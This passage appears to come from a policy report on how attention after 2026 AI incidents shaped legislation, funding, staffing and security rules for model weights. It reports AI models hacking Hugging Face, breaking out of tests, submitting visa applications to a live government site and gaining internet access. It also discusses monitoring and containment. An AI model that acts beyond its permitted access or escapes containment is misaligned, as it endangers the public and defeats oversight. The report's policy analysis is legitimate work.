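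By autumn, many legislators were more concerned with stopping AI agents. In September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST to find ways to discover and control agents. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy later announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by agents if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). It is less clear what a developer would owe if someone stole its model and used the copy to hack a hospital.

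Most of the legislators' proposals after the breach treated the intruder as the problem. Hugging Face stores AI models, so legislators could instead have treated its failure to keep intruders out as a warning about AI security. A kill switch might have stopped the attack sooner, but it would not have made Hugging Face harder to break into. Birkland anticipated this kind of choice in later work on events as symbols.

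### How procedure slowed the bills

The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act was 269 pages long and covered research funding, cybersecurity, school lessons, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. It also included a modest measure on model theft, under which Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would examine the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit could give outsiders some of the evidence they lack without requiring companies to change anything first.

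If Obernolte and Trahan had filed the draft as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Each committee can delay a bill that covers subjects in its jurisdiction. If each of the eight independently had an 80% chance of approving its part in time, the chance that all eight would do so would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A bill that needed only one committee would have an 80% chance of approval in time. The real difference is probably smaller, because committees often give up their claim on a bill.

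Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, one for each subject, so that a dispute in one committee wouldn't hold up the rest. Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills sent to it, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a single bill that recombined the separate ones.

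As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on several of the subjects it covers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

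Uncontroversial bills can get through a committee quickly. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee put off possible changes to the centre's funding. It also approved the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act that day (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*).

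The House can move much faster when voters feel a problem directly. In September it voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, partly because the bill demanded so little. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that the bill then failed in the Senate because most Democrats objected that it only required state regulators to consider new standards. A bill on model theft would have to be just as mild to move as quickly, and it would not have angry customers pushing for it.

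On 15 September, ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. They described recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI hadn't known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to publish. Don Beyer, who had appeared on the AI Security Forum's Washington programme the year before, led the letter, and Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu also signed it.

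The House left for its election recess a day early that week, although more than 100 Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel it. Johnson had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip the usual steps if nobody objects. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

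Democrat Mark Warner tried the same route on 29 September with the AI Risk Management and Security Act, but Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was also working on an AI safety bill, with Republican majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

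The White House offered a voluntary alternative, also on 29 September. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or what standard the auditor should apply.

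*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Baumgartner and Jones might see this as negative feedback, in which a policy monopoly answers outside pressure with a concession that leaves it in control. But outside audits could produce useful information, especially if auditors also check how well a company protects its model weights.

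The executive branch moved faster after another incident in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days, the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

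The president needed no committee's agreement to issue these instructions, but a president can withdraw them just as easily. A law would stay in force until Congress repealed it or a court struck it down.

### What the responses would protect

The table sorts 19 of the main responses by what they would mainly protect and gives their status in early December. Some responses address more than one danger, so the third column lists measures against attacks on AI systems even if the response is mainly about something else.

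| Response in 2026 | Mainly protects | Measure against attacks on AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | AI systems from attackers | Action against foreign copying | Approved in committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | AI systems from attackers | A permanent federal centre | Approved in committee |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | AI systems from attackers | Reporting of flaws in AI | Approved in committee |
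| BLADE Act | AI systems from attackers | Sanctions for distillation | In talks on the defence bill |
| S. 4656 | AI systems from attackers | Covers theft of weights from military suppliers | Introduced |
| Executive Order 14409 and its companion memorandum | Others from AI-enabled attacks | Help with securing data centres | Issued |
| House hearing on AI security | Others from AI-enabled attacks | Discussion of copied models and vulnerable agents | Held on 4 June |
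| Suspension of Anthropic's top models | Others from AI-enabled attacks | – | Ended after nearly three weeks |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Others from AI-enabled attacks | – | Announced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | People from an AI acting on its own | Reports of stolen weights | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | People from an AI acting on its own | Reports of access to weights | In committee; under revision |
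| AI Kill Switch Act | People from an AI acting on its own | – | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | People from an AI acting on its own | – | Announced |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | People from an AI acting on its own | – | Blocked in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | People from an AI acting on its own | – | In committee |
| Letter from ten representatives | People from an AI acting on its own | A general call for "security" | Recess began that week |
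| White House accord | People from an AI acting on its own | – | Signed; voluntary |
| White House demand for incident reports | People from an AI acting on its own | Unclear; includes "breaches" | Process under design |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | People from an AI acting on its own | Briefings after a system is compromised | Formed on 19 November |

Five of the 19 (26%) are mainly about protecting AI systems, and another five include some measure for it, for a total of 53%. Hung and colleagues found that a similar share of federal documents, 48.5%, mentioned AI security, though the two figures measure different things. In both cases, AI security comes up often but is less often the main subject.

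The 26% is a rough figure because it counts a hearing the same as an executive order, and because several items could go in another category. For example, the AI Security and Innovation Act would make permanent a centre that also tests models for dangerous abilities. Moving that bill to another category would lower the share to 21%.

Two of the five bills in the first category address copying by foreign companies. The measures on stolen weights mostly deal with reporting thefts. Reporting is cheaper for companies than the protections at RAND's higher security levels, and legislators can defend it without knowing how to secure a data centre. It could also help show whether stricter rules are necessary.

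Attention to AI in general has lasted well beyond the July breach. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress that November. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been concerned mainly about their electricity bills.

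On 19 November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer and Moran are two of its three leaders. According to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, they cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's report that its own models had also broken out of tests. The caucus plans to brief members quickly after AI incidents and to help those on other committees contribute to AI bills. That could help because no single committee is responsible for the subject, but a caucus can't approve legislation.

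Downs expected interest to fade once people learned what a solution would cost. Paul's question about prescription software shows that legislators had begun to discuss the costs by September, yet interest was still strong in December. Less than five months had passed and new incidents kept occurring, so this doesn't refute Downs. A year with few new incidents would be a better test of his prediction.

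Within AI security, interest has lasted longest in distillation, which was still under discussion almost two years after the complaints about DeepSeek. Rivalry with China probably sustains that interest between incidents. Events have drawn less attention to security against other thieves and against tampering. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals in Congress as safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and kill switches. The list doesn't include protecting models from theft, though several of the proposals could cover it.

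Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have discussed creating a special committee on AI, which could let future bills go through fewer than eight committees. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. Bills that haven't become law by 3 January will expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and decide whether to keep the provisions on stolen weights.

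## Effects on priorities, money and staff

Public and policy attention should affect budgets and schedules sooner than it affects laws. Congress can give an agency more money without first agreeing on rules for AI companies, and a company can delay a model to improve its security without waiting for Congress. After the incidents of 2026, Britain promised its AI Security Institute much more money and OpenAI slowed its research, but the budget of the main US centre for testing AI models did not change. Much of the new money and effort went towards protecting other things from AI, though some of it helps to protect AI systems too.

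### Public budgets before and after the incidents

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for more funding. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives NIST's total budget as $1.85 billion, so the centre received about 0.5%. NIST had $55 million for all its research and measurement work on AI.

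The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would double the centre's budget to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. This was before the breach at Hugging Face became public. The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Obernolte cited it at a hearing as a sign that the centre's work was urgent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources.

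In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, still had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also lost staff and had no permanent leader. Even if Obernolte's bill passed, the appropriations committees would normally still have to provide the money.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a larger budget to begin with, but the government had not planned to expand it. In October 2025, DSIT (2025), the department that then ran the institute, set out £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. It described this as enough to maintain current operations, though this was a 9% cut before inflation. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. If the institute spends the money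 evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The table compares the two bodies' budgets with some of the public money for developing and using AI.

| Recipient | Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US | Testing models and writing guidelines | $10 million a year since fiscal 2024 |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Research and testing | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
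| Genesis Mission, US | Using AI to speed up science | More than $5 billion, committed by about 15 agencies |
| UKRI's AI funding, UK | AI research and its practical uses | £1.6 billion over four years |
| Sovereign AI Unit, UK | Backing British AI companies | Up to £500 million, plus £140 million announced in October 2026 |

The Genesis Mission figure comes from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, which also reports that a Senate committee recommended up to $467.8 million for the mission's work at the Energy Department in fiscal 2027. That is about 47 times CAISI's budget. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, plans to spend an average of £400 million a year on AI, more than six times the AI Security Institute's original allocation. These ratios are only a rough guide to the priority of AI security, because some of the money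 for AI research may pay for security work, and CAISI and the AI Security Institute also study dangers other than attacks on AI systems.

Most of Britain's new AI security money is for protecting people and computers from AI-enabled attacks. HM Treasury listed £415 million under "AI Security". Of this, £165 million is for defences against biological threats, £60 million is for using AI agents in cyber defence, and £70 million is for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in essential services and the wider economy. The remaining £120 million, or 29%, is for the AI Security Institute, and only part of the institute's work is about protecting AI systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that the government set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue.

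Another £60 million will go to a public procurement scheme that covers AI security, health and social care. If officials used the scheme to buy better protection for the government's own AI systems, it could improve AI security more than some of the money labelled as AI security funding.

### CISA's lost staff

Political attention can also cost an agency money. Trump officials justified shrinking CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, partly by alleging that its work on misinformation amounted to censorship. Roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 of them took buyouts, and managers reportedly moved some of the remaining staff to immigration enforcement. The White House then proposed a fiscal 2026 budget that would have cut 1,083 of the agency's 3,732 posts.

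The administration proposed further cuts for fiscal 2027, which MeriTalk put at $707 million when the budget came out in April. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* put them at $385 million and about 867 posts by the time of a Senate hearing on 19 November. When asked whether he would recommend more money, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, said he would first have to find out where the gaps were.

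Plans for hiring nevertheless grew during 2026. CISA's acting director first proposed 300 new employees, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). In June the homeland security secretary said that the agency probably needed about 600. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others, and that the usual limits on hiring had been waived (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*).

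Even if nobody else leaves, CISA would have about 400 fewer people after 600 hires than it had in January 2025. It would have about 600 fewer if the reported loss of nearly 1,000 already accounts for the first 200 hires. The new staff will mostly defend government networks and essential services, so the hiring drive is mainly a response to attacks on those targets. Some might help AI developers, but the White House announcement doesn't give a number.

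CISA's losses also show that a growing threat doesn't automatically bring resources. The agency lost a third of its staff while attackers were getting faster at exploiting software flaws.

### Priorities inside companies

Anthropic gave security a high priority before legislators showed much interest in it. In late 2023 its security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the company's model weights. He said the file got more security resources than anything else. Clinton worried more about what a criminal, terrorist group or hostile state might do with the model than about losing valuable property.

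Anthropic's security staff had also grown quickly. Jeffrey Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that in 2022 the security team was just him and one colleague, both working on it part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. The company had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, so perhaps a tenth worked on security.

A large team doesn't show what a company will do when security conflicts with a release date. Clinton said his staff had to keep the weights safe while letting researchers move fast. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to SL4.

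In August 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also stopped research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

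The company said that the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays. One of the few costs it put a number on was monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. The effect on the company's total depends on how much it monitors. If *m* is the monitored share of all the computing it uses to run models, then

increase in total computing = 0.2 × m

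Monitoring half of it would raise the total by 10%. That is a large expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but much less than the third of a company's budget that Ladish guessed SL5 would take.

A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trained its frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

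OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, but its competitors could keep working during them. The pauses are therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than a statement that security matters. They are weaker evidence that the change will last, because OpenAI set these requirements for itself and could relax them, as Anthropic did with SL4.

OpenAI designed most of the changes to contain its models rather than prevent theft, but some should do both. A training cluster with no internet connection gives an intruder fewer ways to send out a stolen model. OpenAI also reduced the number of standing privileges, which let staff or software use sensitive systems at any time, so a spy with a stolen password should be able to reach less. But a monitor that checks for model misbehavior may do nothing to stop an engineer who copies the weights or describes the model's architecture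 to a rival.

### Whether attention caused the spending

These changes followed months of alarming news, but AI also became more dangerous and more valuable in that time. Either trend could have increased spending on security even if the press had ignored the incidents.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's slowdown in August. One was the breach at Hugging Face, and the other was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. The evidence about Astra might have led to much the same measures without a public incident. The two reasons are also connected, since a weaker model probably couldn't have broken into Hugging Face.

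Commercial growth can also lead developers to spend more on security. In the example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a developer that would lose $5 billion from a theft should spend $347 million on security. If its AI model became four times as valuable, it should spend $794 million, even without any press coverage of AI security. The growth of Anthropic's team between 2022 and 2024 fits this explanation better than one based on public pressure.

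Comparing Britain with the United States helps to separate the effect of attention on funding from the effect of danger, because both governments faced the same models and heard about the same incidents. Britain gave its institute more money while the United States left its centre's budget unchanged, so rising capability alone can't explain the difference. British officials also knew in October 2025 that models were improving, but still planned a flat budget.

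Public concern about the incidents is one explanation for Britain's change of plan. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also mentioned flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP, which led governments and companies to shut down websites on 22 October. The shutdowns came only two days before the announcement, so officials had probably settled most of the package by then.

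However, Britain got a new prime minister in July 2026, who might have wanted to spend more on AI anyway. The British Budget also came earlier, on 28 October, while the US Congress was still working on spending for fiscal 2027. If Congress gives CAISI a large increase, the two countries may turn out to differ mostly in how quickly they acted.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the share of their total budget spent on security, with separate figures for protecting weights and containing models. If that share rose steadily with the company's value, it would suggest that self-interest was the cause. A jump soon after an incident at a competitor would suggest that attention was the cause, particularly if the company's own models had not changed much. If the jump disappeared a year later, that would suggest the attention hadn't lasted.

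### The cost of SL5

SL5 is far more expensive than the measures that governments and companies added in 2026. Ladish guesses that it would cost a third of a company's budget, and RAND guesses that some of the research could take up to five years. Both figures are rough, but they help explain why a company might never pay for SL5 on its own.

Suppose a developer has an annual budget of $30 billion. A third of that is $10 billion a year. SL5 is worth buying for the company if

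reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft > $10 billion

If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, SL5 isn't worth buying for the company even if theft would otherwise be certain. If a theft would cost society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion, SL5 is worth buying from society's point of view if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. The $30 billion and the losses are illustrative, and a richer company would have more to lose. The result would also change if SL5 were much cheaper than Ladish guessed.

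Sharing the research could reduce each developer's cost. Suppose it would take $2 billion to design tamper-resistant hardware for storing model weights, and each of five developers would gain $600 million from having it. No developer would pay for the whole design alone, but the five could split the cost, each paying $400 million. However, each would prefer to use the design for free while the other four paid $500 million each.

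Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Their experts ranked partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance. Governments could also provide what companies can't easily buy, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to break in and more thorough vetting of staff with access to sensitive systems.

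Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to protect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could instead require every developer to meet the same standard, or charge them all a fee and spend it on shared research. Either would stop a developer from leaving the cost to its rivals. Public money is better justified where the benefit goes mainly to people who aren't the developers' customers, or where only a government can do the work.

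Current budgets are also far too small to pay for SL5 at even one company. The $10 billion in the example is 1,000 times what CAISI receives in a year. With a small increase, the centre could do more by helping to write standards and test methods that several developers could use.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee good security. Ladish pointed out that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms in which people applying for security clearances described their debts and relationships. Officials had strong reasons to protect those records. Ladish still favoured a partnership between the government and AI companies, partly because the companies needed the government's expertise.

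A five-year research programme would also have to outlast the surge of concern that led to its funding. If Anthony Downs was right that interest fades once people learn the cost, it would help supporters to secure money for several years at once. Britain's plan for the AI Security Institute runs to 2030, while CAISI has to ask Congress for money every year.

### Too few people with both skills

More money helps only if there are people to hire. Clinton said in 2023 that "there are no AI security experts," so Anthropic looked for excellent security engineers who were willing to learn about AI quickly. Ladish described a reading group that Clinton ran to train security engineers, and said many more people had begun asking how to enter the field.

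Governments find it harder to hire staff because they pay less. Kratsios told Congress that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more at a company. He wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty", temporary government jobs after which they could return to industry. This would spread knowledge between companies and the government, but an official who expects to return to an AI company may be reluctant to criticise it.

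Britain's institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The institute's growth shows that a government can recruit specialists when it pays for them and gives them interesting work. The US government has also done this outside CAISI, hiring nearly 500 engineers from the private sector in less than a year through its Tech Force programme.

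Hiring can still take longer than politicians expect. In September about 250 people who hoped to join CISA were waiting for security clearance, and the homeland security secretary had said that hiring the 600 people the agency needed could take a year. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, warned that former employees might not want to return after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

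In the short run, a bigger budget may also just move the same few specialists from one employer to another. If CAISI hired ten security engineers from AI companies, the government would understand the companies' defences better, but the companies would have ten fewer people to maintain them. Training new specialists would avoid this problem but take longer.

Research grants can bring new people into the field. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. According to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, the institute's first Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. That is enough for at least 25 projects, but the fund also covered AI misuse and human oversight, so only some of them would train people to protect AI systems.

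AI may ease the shortage. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A small team could then watch far more activity than it can now. But someone would still have to judge whether the defending models were working. An attacker who hijacked one of them might also gain access to the systems it protected.

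## Effects on the design of security rules and measures

Attention also affects which security rules governments write and which protections companies build. Legislators can often agree to require companies to publish their security plans even if few voters care about AI security. They need much broader support to require companies to meet a security standard, and companies need years of notice if the standard calls for new chips or buildings.

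### How much force the rules have

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to get American developers to protect their systems. The RAND researchers drew on existing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

Under the strictest approach, Congress would turn CAISI, NIST's testing centre, into a regulator. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train would have to defend against attacks by states, under standards set at roughly SL3 and SL4, short of SL5. Government hackers would test their defences, and developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical flaw. If it missed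 the deadline, the regulator could fine it, halt its training runs or name it publicly.

The White House budget office could instead set security conditions for the AI that federal agencies use by extending FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, to cover AI developers. A developer that disliked the conditions could avoid them by giving up its federal customers. Companies could also form their own body to certify members' security, with outside audits and a public register. Or they could go on regulating themselves while the government helped with test break-ins, staff vetting and intelligence about attackers.

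Mitch and colleagues rated the approaches for security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They didn't rate political support, but the legal basis of each approach suggests whose agreement it would need.

| Approach | Whose support it needs | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal security standards | Both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 senators, and the president | High | High | High |
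| Approval for federal use | The White House and the officials who write procurement rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Enough large developers to make staying out embarrassing | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies willing to share staff and intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

The approach that would protect models best is also the hardest to adopt, judging by the slow progress of the federal bills. The White House could set conditions for its suppliers without Congress, but a later president could withdraw them. If public attention stayed low, the country would probably end up with certification or self-regulation, however large the danger.

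A rule can also lose force after it is adopted if nobody pays for enforcement. The office that enforces US rules on medical records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches rose sharply. FedRAMP has had such long delays that some agencies used cloud services it hadn't approved. The payment card industry wrote its own security rules, but some of the scanning tools used in its tests missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

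These cases show how each kind of scheme can fail, but they don't confirm the ratings in the table. Mitch and colleagues found little public data on how secure the regulated companies were and couldn't say which approach had worked best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois enacted AI safety laws before Congress did. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's law in the state Senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three laws use the same basic template. Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

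California's law came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A developer could probably comply with protections that would stop only amateurs, as long as it described them honestly and followed its plan.

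The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is more demanding. CSET describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, whose requirement for "adequate" protection is otherwise vague. Developers that sign the code must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including criminals, other outsiders and disloyal staff. They must then meet a list of security objectives, for example by keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights in storage, and checking the background of anyone who could read or alter them. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

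| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it, from 2028 | Name the attackers to stop and meet listed objectives |
| When a theft is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | Whether or not anyone is hurt |
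| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Outside check on security | No audit required | No audit required | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | Outside reviews if the developer lacks expertise |

The injury condition excludes most thefts. Suppose spies copied a model's weights in March and quietly used them to read diplomats' email. The developer would have no duty to report the theft under any of the three state laws. If the spies used the copy to attack a hospital in November and a patient died, the developer would have to report the theft. But that duty would begin only once the developer knew of both the theft and its connection to the death, too late for the report to help the hospital.

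A theft could also become reportable if it led to a catastrophe, but the laws define catastrophes narrowly. An incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon such as a pathogen, committed a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An attack by a hacker who directed a stolen model himself might therefore not count, even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

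If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, the same laws require the developer to report it even if nobody is hurt. The drafters evidently saw the value of an early warning, but they didn't require one for stolen weights.

New York's legislature had originally passed a stronger bill. National Law Review reported that it covered theft, accidental release and unauthorised access to weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The bill would also have required developers to protect against unauthorised access, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state then amended the law to resemble California's more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely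 with California*). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes the injury requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, but a gap in one law can be repeated in the others. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice. California's wording on stolen weights may therefore matter more than its drafters expected.

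The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the strongest check, because it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but mainly checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company could pass by carrying out a weak plan perfectly. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk, so disclosure and audits can win support that stricter rules might not.

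Fines under these laws are too small to change security spending much. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a developer that raised its security spending to the best level for society would pay $967 million more and save itself only $306 million. The penalty for not doing so would have to exceed about $661 million to make the extra spending worthwhile. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. With a 2% cap, only a company with revenue above $33 billion could face a penalty that large, even under their strictest approach.

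The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The security rules for American chemical plants support this argument, since the government hadn't updated the plants' cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade and some plants found it irrelevant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards based on the industry's emerging best practices. Such standards could keep up with the technology, but only if the agencies had the staff to revise them.

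The EU code offers a way around part of this disagreement by fixing the objectives and letting developers change the methods. It also suggests that developers compare their defences with outside guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. That report came out in May 2024 and was cited in the official European code by July 2025, a fairly direct effect of specialists' work on the design of rules.

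### Late attention and retrofits

Some protections take so long to build that good rules may arrive too late to help. Brundage argues that secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the time between generations of AI models. Engineers also can't easily add a new feature to a finished chip. Brundage thinks safety research is easier to speed up, because a reasonably safe model can help design the training of its successor.

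Brundage gives no construction times, but a simple calculation shows why they matter. Let *b* be the time it takes to build a protection, *w* the warning time before a model arrives that needs it, and *g* the gap between model generations. If *b* is longer than *w*, then

generations without the protection = (b − w) / g

If a secure data centre takes three years to build and a company learns only one year ahead that it will need one, a company that releases a new model every six months will release four generations without that protection. It could delay those models, but its competitors might not delay theirs. With three years' warning, the data centre would be ready in time and the company would not have to delay any models.

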